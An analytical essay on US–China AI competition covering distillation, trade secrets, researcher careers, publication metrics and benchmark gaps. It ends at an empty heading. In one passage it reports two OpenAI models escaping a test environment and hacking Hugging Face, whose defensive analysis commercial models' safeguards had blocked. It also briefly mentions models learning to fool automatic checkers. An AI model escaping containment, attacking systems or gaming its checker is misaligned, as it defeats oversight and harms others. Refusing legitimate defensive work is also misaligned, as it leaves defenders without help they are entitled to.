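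*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that American developers of open-weight models have fallen behind Chinese ones partly because American companies forbid them to train on the outputs of GPT and Claude, while Chinese companies do so covertly. The essay also credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers and substantial compute. Both groups can read the same public papers, so the gap is evidence that papers alone were not sufficient, but it doesn't show that distillation, much less theft, caused it. The gap may also reflect which American companies release open models, since the best-funded developers mostly keep theirs closed.

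### American companies building on Chinese models

By 2026, ideas and models were flowing in both directions. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, according to figures quoted by Sequoia Capital. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. One of them, the San Francisco legal AI company Harvey, built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) presents this as a sign of Chinese models' appeal. The article comes from Chinese state media, which have an interest in that conclusion, but Harvey also described the model's results as promising.

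Some American companies also train their models on the output of Chinese models. Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Kimi K2.5. This was distillation too, but Sequoia Capital considers it lawful because Kimi is an open model.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company, which used a Chinese model to help defend itself. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed them to examine, so it used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead.

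Like distillation, open sharing narrows a gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. Epoch AI doubts that the difference is large, because companies with plenty of compute can copy good ideas from those with little, especially when the models are open. However, most of the known American users of Chinese open models are building products or smaller models. Nobody has shown that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google builds its best models on Chinese weights, although their researchers can read the Chinese papers.

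### Whether theft adds much to what is free

The abundance of free material suggests that theft adds little, since a stolen secret helps a company only if it goes beyond the papers, software and models the company already has. Most of V3's foundations were public, competitors needed only an announcement to start working on reasoning models, and Chinese researchers have repeatedly solved problems without anyone explaining the solutions to them.

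Free material can't give any competitor an advantage, because all of them have it. American companies presumably withhold the knowledge they think is most valuable. What they withhold could therefore be a small part of what goes into a model and still account for most of the American lead. The amount withheld has also probably grown since 2023, so the abundance of free papers is a weaker argument against the importance of theft now than it was in 2022.

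V4 gives an idea of what the remainder contains. During training, the model's error rate sometimes jumped, and restarting from an earlier copy didn't prevent further jumps. DeepSeek's researchers remedied this by capping extreme values inside the model and, when trouble began, letting a slightly older copy of the weights choose the experts. They say they don't fully understand why either remedy works. DeepSeek published its remedies, but a more secretive company would keep such findings private, and a rival that stole them before a large run could avoid wasting weeks of computing.

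Which side is right depends on how much American companies' secret methods improve on public ones. Effective compute at the frontier doubles about every three months. If the secret methods made training four times as efficient as the best public ones, stealing and fully exploiting all of them would be worth about six months, roughly the whole present gap. If they made training only 1.5 times as efficient, doing so would be worth less than two months. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer.

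Chinese companies' use of compute suggests that they don't have everything their competitors leave unpublished. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A company that already had its competitors' findings would still need some experiments, but it should be able to skip many of them.

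## Careers of Chinese AI researchers: Microsoft Research Asia, American labs and returnees

A research paper leaves out much of what its authors learned, such as which ideas they dropped and how they could tell that a training run was going wrong. A competitor can get some of that knowledge by hiring the authors. Economists have direct evidence of such "learning by hiring", according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) suggests the effect may be especially strong in AI, because people learn the skills mostly by working at well-equipped companies and take their working habits with them when they leave.

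### What a researcher may take to a new job

American law lets people take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's trade secrets. Courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave one lab and immediately join a rival.

A researcher might spend two years on reinforcement learning at an American company and then join one in Beijing. She could advise her new colleagues to read a sample of the model's answers every morning, because a rising score sometimes means that the model has learned to fool the automatic checker. That is general skill, which she is free to share. She could also recommend an algorithm from a published paper, which anyone may use. But if she told them which mixture of training problems worked best at her old company, a result that took months of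 computing to find, she would probably be disclosing a trade secret, even if she was speaking from memory.

When a company hires a researcher from a rival and its next model is better, outsiders can't tell whether she contributed her own skill or her old employer's secrets. Download logs can show that someone copied files, but they don't record conversations, and the researcher herself may not be sure which of her knowledge is secret. Sharing secrets would be espionage only if a state had directed or supported her. Career records can therefore show who had the opportunity to pass on know-how, but not what they passed on or for whom.

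### Microsoft Research Asia

Many leaders of Chinese AI learned to do research at the Beijing laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft announced the laboratory in front of Chinese government officials and planned to spend about $80 million on it over six years (Microsoft, 1998). Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher, built it up.

The laboratory worked on speech, vision and language, and published its results. A staff member quoted by Microsoft called its culture better than a university's because its researchers could spend nearly all their time on research, while professors may spend half of theirs on grant proposals. Students could learn there how to choose a problem and write a paper that a leading conference would accept. By 2014, the laboratory had trained more than 4,500 interns and its researchers had published over 4,000 papers (Microsoft, 2014). Microsoft has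 given fellowships to 452 doctoral students from across the Asia-Pacific region since 1999.

The laboratory's best-known result is ResNet, which Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun published in 2015. Adding layers to a neural network ought to make it more capable, but beyond a certain depth networks became harder to train and made more mistakes, even on their own training data. In ResNet, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to what came in:

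output = input + correction

A block with nothing useful to contribute can learn a correction close to zero, and the signals that adjust the weights can travel back through the addition without fading. The team trained a network with 152 layers and won that year's main image recognition contest. Transformers use the same kind of connection, so American and Chinese language models both depend on an idea from Beijing.

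ResNet's four authors later joined or founded companies in the United States and China. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in California and later to MIT. Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company. Zhang also went to Megvii and later became chief scientist of StepFun, one of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026. Ren co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company. All of these employers could have used ResNet without hiring an author, because the paper was public, but they also gained people who had shown they could solve such problems.

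Other former staff have run much of China's AI establishment. Microsoft's *微软亚洲研究院院友会* (2024), the laboratory's alumni association web page, lists Zhang Hongjiang as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhang Yaqin as head of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI, which developed the Yi models. *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024), a New York Times article, reports that researchers left for important jobs at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

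Daya Guo and Zhihong Shao, whom DeepSeek listed among R1's core contributors, both did research at the laboratory as students. Shao was the lead author of the paper that introduced GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

Lists of Microsoft Research Asia's famous alumni can mislead because they leave out everyone who didn't become famous. Microsoft has counted its interns and fellows, but there seems to be no public count of where they went, so the share who joined Chinese AI companies is unknown. Some clearly went abroad, since the alumni association has branches in Seattle and Silicon Valley as well as in China. The laboratory chose its interns from the best students at China's best universities. Many of them would have done well without Microsoft, so their success doesn't show how much they learned there.

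IBM also opened a research laboratory in Beijing, in 1995, and Google opened an AI centre there in 2017. IBM has since closed its research operations in China, and Google has cut back its presence. Neither seems to have influenced Chinese AI as much as Microsoft. Chinese companies also opened laboratories in America. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 and 2015.

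### The dispute over keeping the laboratory open

In January 2024, Senator Josh Hawley called on Microsoft to close the laboratory, writing that no American company should work with China on AI in any way (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*). The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a series of papers that the laboratory's scientists wrote with researchers linked to the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. It also says that Megvii, which supplies surveillance equipment to officials in Xinjiang, reportedly trained its software on a Microsoft database.

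The database was public, so Megvii didn't need the laboratory to get it. The joint papers are a better argument, because people who write a paper together teach each other things that the paper leaves out. American officials also worried that Chinese spies might infiltrate the laboratory, or that its researchers might leave for companies close to the Chinese government. The New York Times called both worries hypothetical. Many researchers had already left for Chinese companies by then, but changing jobs is legal.

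Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the laboratory by saying that countries succeed "when they learn from the world". Its supporters inside the company pointed to the inventions and talent it had produced for Microsoft. The company also kept its staff in China off the small teams that had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, and limited their work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. Researchers who moved to a new branch in Vancouver could use OpenAI's systems freely.

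Because of these restrictions, someone who left the Beijing laboratory for a Chinese language-model company in 2023 is unlikely to have known how OpenAI had trained GPT-4, though they probably knew how to run a research project very well.

Microsoft also stopped taking interns from Chinese universities on the US government's Entity List, a trade blacklist. *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, translates Chinese students' reactions. One student at a blacklisted university wrote that Huawei hired the most graduates from there, followed by military units and state-owned companies, and that the blacklist affected none of these employers. This is one anonymous comment, but students whom Microsoft turns away can still do research, and may do it for employers that American officials like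 even less. Ding has argued that the United States benefits from access to research networks like Microsoft's, and that some leakage comes with that access.

Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but decided to move some of its best people abroad instead, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Standard as *Microsoft retreats in China*. In 2024 the company offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China transfers to the United States or three other Western countries, but only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

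That result weakens the case for closing the laboratory to keep know-how out of China. The people who refused to move kept what they knew, and Chinese institutions could hire them. About 17% of Microsoft's staff in China were already quitting each year in the mid-2010s, a rate at which half of any group is gone within four years. Departing staff took their skills to Chinese employers throughout the laboratory's best years, and both governments knew it.

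### How many Chinese researchers stay in America

American AI depends heavily on people who grew up in China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022, and classified them by where they earned their first degree and where they worked.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
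| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Among the authors working at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had a first degree from China (38%) than from the United States (37%).

The share working in China rose by 17 percentage points in three years, almost exactly as much as the share educated there. This suggests that China gained mainly by educating more researchers who then stayed, rather than by attracting people back from America. However, a NeurIPS author may work on something far from language models. The figures also probably undercount staff at the American companies with the best models, because those companies were publishing less by 2022.

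Studies that follow individuals find that most Chinese researchers who reach American institutions stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace identified 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 of them still did. An older study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 90% of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates across science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in early 2017.

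Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower prices.

Only thirteen researchers in a hundred return, but even that can matter, because a company may need only one person who has run a large training job. Research summarized in *State Level Representation of Chinese Scholars Mobility* (2024) found that more Chinese researchers were going home in the late 2010s, although about as many were leaving China. The number arriving in America may be shrinking. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026).

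### Senior researchers who moved to Chinese companies

A few people have gone straight from senior jobs at American companies to Chinese ones. Anderson (2016) records an early case in *Alibaba Cloud hires former Microsoft Bing researcher Zhou Jingren*. Zhou later ran the Alibaba laboratory that makes the Qwen models. He left Microsoft six years before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have brought Alibaba the methods behind it, though he surely brought experience of running large computing systems.

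More recent recruits could have known much more. Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google and worked on its Gemini models, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI group. Yao Shunyu worked on agents at OpenAI before joining Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Both men had seen unpublished work at a leading American lab. Nobody has publicly accused either of taking secrets, and their new employers had obvious lawful reasons to hire them.

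These two moves came too late to explain how Chinese companies narrowed the gap, because most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025. They may help explain why the gap stayed fairly small afterwards.

People also leave Chinese laboratories for America. In November 2026 Jing Liu, a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia who works on computing systems for AI, announced a move to the University of Utah, according to *FAST 最佳论文得主、微软亚研刘璟，将入职犹他大学，正招募 PhD 和 RA* (张, 2026). Job moves, like open research, narrow the gap only if Chinese companies gain more from them than American ones do, and Epoch AI doubts that the difference is large in either case.

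### The careers of DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek credits its researchers by name, so their careers can be traced. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, to look up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 and a history of employers or universities for 201.

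Of those 201 researchers, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had had some American affiliation, and 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce first-rate AI researchers at home. They also describe the returnees' move back to China as a one-way transfer of American knowledge.

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two more papers, including the one on V4. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. The other 85 have no recorded history, so the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41%, if none of them had stayed in China, to 65%, if all of them had.

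A more serious problem is that OpenAlex uses software to identify authors, which can merge different people who have the same name. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a fuel cell company, all unlikely places to find future language-model engineers. The study lists a Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University among its most influential researchers, but the well-known Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook is an atmospheric scientist. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States during his career. In published accounts, he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran investment firms in China.

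Errors like these usually add foreign employers that a person never had, so the real number with American experience is probably lower than 49. Missing records have the opposite effect, because someone who studied in America but published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

Merged profiles also weaken Zegart and Johnston's finding that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than people thought. In early 2025, Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* described them as mostly new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Zegart and Johnston disputed this common view using publication records, in which the average author had 61 papers. That is unusually high for a recent graduate, and other people with the same names probably wrote some of those papers.

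Researchers "trained in China" were not necessarily trained by Chinese institutions, either. Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing, but an American company funded and ran the training there. The study lists Guo at Microsoft's British laboratory, although he did his doctorate jointly with the Beijing laboratory. The same training can count as Chinese or foreign, depending on how OpenAlex labels such a job.

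Despite these faults, the list of American institutions is useful because it includes only one author with a tie to Google and none with a tie to OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the others were at universities. OpenAlex would miss an engineer who never published, so the list may omit a few former employees. But if large numbers of people had moved from the leading American labs to DeepSeek before R1, some should have appeared. So as of early 2025, DeepSeek probably hadn't learned much about those labs' private methods by hiring their staff. That removes one innocent explanation for any unpublished American method found in R1, though nobody has publicly identified one.

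The Hoover study can't show how many Chinese researchers leave America, because it started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's models, almost all of whom live in China. In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Carnegie's finding that 87% of leading Chinese researchers stayed in the United States is compatible with this, because Carnegie started with people in America and checked where they went. Zegart and Johnston go too far when they say that the United States doesn't retain the researchers it trains, since their figures describe only the minority who joined one Chinese company.

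Zegart and Johnston also describe time abroad as a strategic national investment, in which China sends promising researchers out to acquire knowledge and bring it home. The career data can't support that claim, because a student who takes a one-year post in California and then goes home for a good job has the same record as one sent by the state. Zegart and Johnston admit elsewhere in the paper that such data provide little evidence of intent.

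### Suspicion of Chinese-born staff

Some people, such as the investor Ben Horowitz, think labs with so many Chinese researchers cannot keep secrets, and the Gladstone report warned about insiders.

The security argument applies even to researchers who would never volunteer to spy, because they might give in to pressure. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and many researchers in America have parents or other relatives in China whom officials could threaten. Lohn told Congress's advisory commission that China has both tempted and coerced AI researchers to come to China. He cited the Thousand Talents Program as the temptation and Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force people living abroad to return, as the coercion, but he named no AI researcher whom Fox Hunt had forced home.

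An employer may well learn something from a researcher's nationality, but far too little to identify a spy. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China, roughly the proportion MacroPolo found at American institutions. Suppose five of the 1,000 secretly work for Chinese intelligence, and four of those five are from China. The researchers from China are then over six times as likely to be spies as their colleagues, yet 376 of the 380 are innocent. If the company fired all 380, it would lose more than a third of its researchers, and one spy would remain.

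In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that later spread to academics who had failed to disclose ties to China. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Some of the others were in China, beyond the courts' reach, so the low conviction rate doesn't mean that they were all innocent. But prosecutors dropped several cases against professors, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

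The campaign frightened many people who had not been accused of anything. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and reported in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023) that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. Even so, if suspicion drives a few experienced people to Chinese companies, those companies gain know-how without espionage.

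Many security-minded analysts therefore want America to attract more Chinese researchers. Lohn urged Congress to make the country more welcoming to foreign talent, partly to undercut China's efforts to draw people back. Simon thinks openness has been the American system's main advantage and that recent policies have narrowed it. A 2025 CNAS paper, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), proposed a "weaponized brain drain" of China's best AI researchers, provided that they worked on nonsensitive subjects.

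The condition CNAS attached is awkward, because the researchers most worth attracting could work on the most sensitive subjects. To reduce the risk without sorting people by birthplace, labs can limit each secret to the people who need it, record who copies what, and require everyone to disclose outside jobs. Linwei Ding's uploads and undisclosed company, which exposed him at Google, would have been just as suspicious if he had been born in the United States.

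## China's share of AI research output

People who credit China's AI progress to its own researchers often point to how much those researchers publish. China produces more AI papers and patents than any other country, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Most of the figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) tracks countries' shares over 25 years. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports counts for ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences.

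| Measure | Year | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI papers, with full credit to every country involved | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | Stanford HAI |
| AI papers, with credit split between countries | 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% | Hung |
| Citations to AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | Stanford HAI |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers of the year | 2024 | 41 | 46 | Stanford HAI |
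| ICLR papers, with credit split between institutions | 2026 | 28.1% | 28.3% | South China Morning Post |
| Granted AI patents | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | Stanford HAI |
| Later patents' citations to AI patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 30 | 50 | Stanford HAI |

### Counting papers

Stanford HAI's figure for China's share of papers is lower than Hung's partly because its total includes papers with no known country, which made up 39.3% of the total in 2024. Without those papers, China's share that year is about 29%, closer to Hung's 33.1%.

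By Hung's count, China's share rose from 17.0% in 2015 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 15.6% to 12.0%. Starting in 2015 exaggerates China's rise, because its share had been 28.7% in 2010 before falling to a low around 2016.

Hung and Stanford HAI both used OpenAlex, the catalogue that seems to have confused some of DeepSeek's researchers with other people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) used a different database, Web of Science, and found an even steeper rise. China's share of computer science articles in top journals grew from 2.4% in 2000 to 42.5% in 2021. These figures cover all of computer science, though, and leave out the conferences where much of the most influential AI research appears.

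The counting method can decide which country leads at the conferences. A chart of ICLR papers that spread on social media in 2026 gave mainland China about 44% and the United States about 32%. It covered the 50 institutions with the most papers and gave each institution full credit for every paper it contributed to. A paper by three Chinese universities therefore counted three times for China, while a paper by Stanford alone counted once for the United States. When the chart's creator, the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, split the credit for each paper, the two countries were almost level.

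The growth in China's share of AI research is clearer than its rank. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's share of NeurIPS authors more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, and that China was the largest contributor by 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among NeurIPS authors in 2025, ahead of Google. China's contribution was not just volume, since Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers, according to AI World.

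Figures for narrower topics can swing too much to be a good guide to a country's ability. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* gives Stanford HAI's counts of papers on responsible AI at selected conferences. China's count rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while America's fell from 788 to 394. American researchers are unlikely to have lost half their capacity for such work in a year.

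### Citations at home and abroad

Citations are a better guide to influence than the number of papers, and China has gained by that measure too. It contributed to 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 41 of those of 2024, while the United States' count fell from 64 to 46. Among the 11 countries and the European Union that Hung compared, China had 38% of all AI papers in 2025 and about 48% of those in the top quarter by citations for their age.

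However, many of China's citations come from other Chinese researchers. Qiu and colleagues found that 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles in top journals, across all the sciences, came from China. The American figure was 37.1%. A large country will naturally cite itself often, so they subtracted what its size would predict:

home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of the world's papers

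China's home bias in citations was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country, compared with 15.9 for the United States. Correcting for this bias moves China from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, also used Web of Science but found nearly the opposite, that China's home bias has been shrinking for years and is no stronger than that of other major countries. They measured home bias by dividing China's actual rate of domestic citation by the rate after randomly shuffling the citations between papers, keeping publication years fixed.

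The two teams disagree about the trend partly because Qiu and colleagues subtract a country's expected share of domestic citations from its actual share, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Suppose the expected share rises from 5% to 20% and the actual share from 35% to 60%. The difference grows from 30 points to 40, but the ratio falls from 7 to 3. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Qiu and colleagues' figures still give a ratio of about 3.8 for China and 1.75 for America. Deng and colleagues also matched papers by year, which matters for a country whose output is growing so fast.

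Neither study is specific to AI, but if AI citations followed the pattern of home bias that Qiu and colleagues found, leaving out domestic citations would cut China's lead over the United States from about 64% to 11%. This would overcorrect in fields where China leads, because Chinese researchers who cite the best work will often cite each other.

Citation counts also don't show whether a paper was original. Deng and colleagues tried to measure originality by scoring papers higher when later researchers cite them without citing the older work they build on. Chinese papers' scores have risen since 2000 and are approaching those of Western papers, although later work still supersedes Chinese papers more often.

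### Patents, bonuses and notable models

China's 74% share of AI patents is the most impressive figure in the table but probably the least informative. In 2015 the United States had 42.8% of the AI patents granted, and China had under 20%. But 44% of Chinese AI patents had not been cited by any later patent, compared with 19% of American ones. The citation figures are also flawed, because inventors everywhere favour patents from their own country and American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work. Patents are also a poor guide to frontier models, because a company that patents a training method has to publish it, which it may not want to do.

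Chinese inventors have had unusual reasons to file patents. Local governments subsidized patents for years, until the national patent office told them in 2021 to phase out the payments by 2025. Companies that qualify as high-technology enterprises pay 15% corporate tax instead of 25%, and owning patents helps them qualify. Universities also paid cash bonuses for papers in prestigious journals until the government told them to stop in 2020. China's share of AI papers grew fastest after that, so the bonuses can't explain most of the recent rise. Publications still help researchers win promotion, however.

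The count of notable models is more relevant to the frontier, and the United States leads it 50 to 30. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria that include technical advances, historical importance and citations. Companies built 92% of the 2025 models. Alibaba built 11, so one company's release schedule can noticeably change China's total. The count includes models regardless of how their developers obtained the methods behind them.

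### What American companies no longer publish

A country's share of papers can rise because others publish less. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of AI research with industry funding grew from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in papers with company authors at five AI conferences. These figures include companies from every country. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points to some evidence that the fall in public research between 2023 and 2024 was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

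This retreat can account for only a small part of China's growing share of all papers. In 2020 China had 20.6% of papers and the United States 18.5%. If a quarter of the American papers came from companies, about the proportion in 2024, and all of them disappeared, China's share would rise by only one point, to 21.6%. It actually rose by 15 points in five years.

The effect on the most-cited papers could be much larger. Companies contributed 17 of the top 100 in 2021 but 6 in 2024, and other researchers filled those 11 places. That could explain much of the American decline from 64 to 46, although some of the missing company papers may have come from outside the United States.

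Publication counts understate American research most where it is most valuable to a spy, because they leave out unpublished work such as a training method OpenAI keeps secret. Chinese companies also hold some work back. MERICS notes that many release slightly older models and keep their most advanced ones closed.

### Chinese methods that foreign companies use

When a foreign competitor adopts a method that a Chinese team published first, that is better evidence of the ability to do original research than any count of papers or citations, because the competitor had every reason to choose the best method available.

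The clearest example for language models is the way they keep track of word order. A transformer compares the tokens in a text with one another, but without extra information it can't tell how far apart they are. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen proposed rotating the vectors that represent each token by an angle that grows with its position. When the model compares a token at position *m* with one at position *n*, only the distance between them affects the result:

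score = q · R((n − m)θ) k

Here q and k are the two tokens' vectors, θ is a fixed angle and R rotates a vector by the angle in brackets. EleutherAI, an open research group, used the method in its GPT-J model within months. Google adopted it for PaLM in 2022, Meta for Llama in 2023 and OpenAI for GPT-OSS in 2025. All four described the choice in their own documentation. Google's and OpenAI's best-known earlier models handled position differently, so there is no sign that Su's team took the idea from them.

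Developers outside China have also adopted DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO. Mistral, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI used versions of it to train reasoning models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose enough about their best models to show whether they use it.

An older example is Faster R-CNN, a computer vision system for finding objects in images. It used a small trained network, instead of a slow separate program, to suggest where objects might be. Facebook's researchers extended it in 2017 to trace the outline of each object. NeurIPS (2025) gave the Faster R-CNN paper its Test of Time award and reported more than 56,700 citations. Three of its four authors did the work at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, so the paper is stronger evidence about Chinese researchers than about Chinese institutions.

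These examples show that Chinese teams can invent things the leaders want, but not how often this happens, because successes are easy to pick out afterwards. In GPT-OSS, for example, the method for tracking position came from Shenzhen, but most of the other components that OpenAI credits came from American and European researchers.

### From research output to independence

The argument for independence is that China's large and influential research output shows its researchers are capable, and that its companies therefore built their models without stolen secrets.

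Publishing AI papers is less closely linked to producing notable models than the argument requires. In Hung's figures, the European Union had a slightly larger share of AI papers than the United States in 2025 (12.4% against 12.0%), yet Stanford HAI counts only two notable models from all of Europe that year. India published 9.8% of the papers but does not appear in Stanford HAI's list of leading model producers. Many AI papers are also about problems other than generative AI. In 2024, more than three times as many publications worldwide dealt with computer vision as with generative AI.

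China published more AI papers than the United States from 2006 to 2016 but did not gain a comparable lead in models. In 2023 it published almost 30% of the world's AI papers, yet its models were still far behind America's on the index that SCSP charted. A large research community evidently isn't enough to produce frontier models without money, chips and companies determined to build them. However, MERICS credits academic and state-backed laboratories with producing much of China's best AI talent and many of its startups.

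China's research has become less reliant on American co-authors. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international collaboration on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by Chinese and American researchers. China's share of AI papers rose quickly over the same period. Knight, writing for Wired, found US-Chinese collaboration in only 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025. But Chinese researchers still used American technology, with 106 Chinese papers at the conference featuring Meta's Llama.

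Even a perfect measure of research ability could not rule out espionage. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have a 90% chance of producing research this strong if its AI companies used only their own and published methods, the same chance if they also used stolen ones, and a 10% chance if they relied on theft alone. Strong research would then be strong evidence against reliance on theft alone, but it would not distinguish between the other two explanations. Good researchers also have the skill to use a stolen method.

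Espionage may have contributed to some of the papers counted in China's share. A former official told Harris and Harris that China circulated unpublished Google research among its university students. If that is true, some of those students may have published work that built on the research.

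## Many Chinese labs near the frontier at the same time

Benchmarks measure how close China is to the frontier more directly than paper counts do, and they show several Chinese companies close behind it at the same time. This might be evidence against espionage, because competing companies would be unlikely to get this close at the same time if China's progress depended on a single stolen secret.

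### Measuring the gap in months

Every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, choosing the values that best predict the actual results, so success on hard tests counts for more. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a simple version of the same idea:

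chance of solving a task = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. When ability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at the task.

A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached its score. A small difference in score can change the lag by months, because American progress comes in jumps. By Epoch AI's scores, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 reached 149.9 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 reached that level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 two weeks later, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first American model to score that high.

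Epoch also found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own results implied about two. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on well-known science and mathematics tests, scoring 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA Diamond. But it scored 44% to 78% on a programming test that NIST had kept private.

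The gap generally seems wider on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a blog analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how long open models took to pass each score after a closed model first did. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, probably because developers train for tests they can see. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

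The private figures may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make the models perform worse, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one private mathematics benchmark. In one exception, Moonshot's next model came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

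### Kimi K3 and its successor

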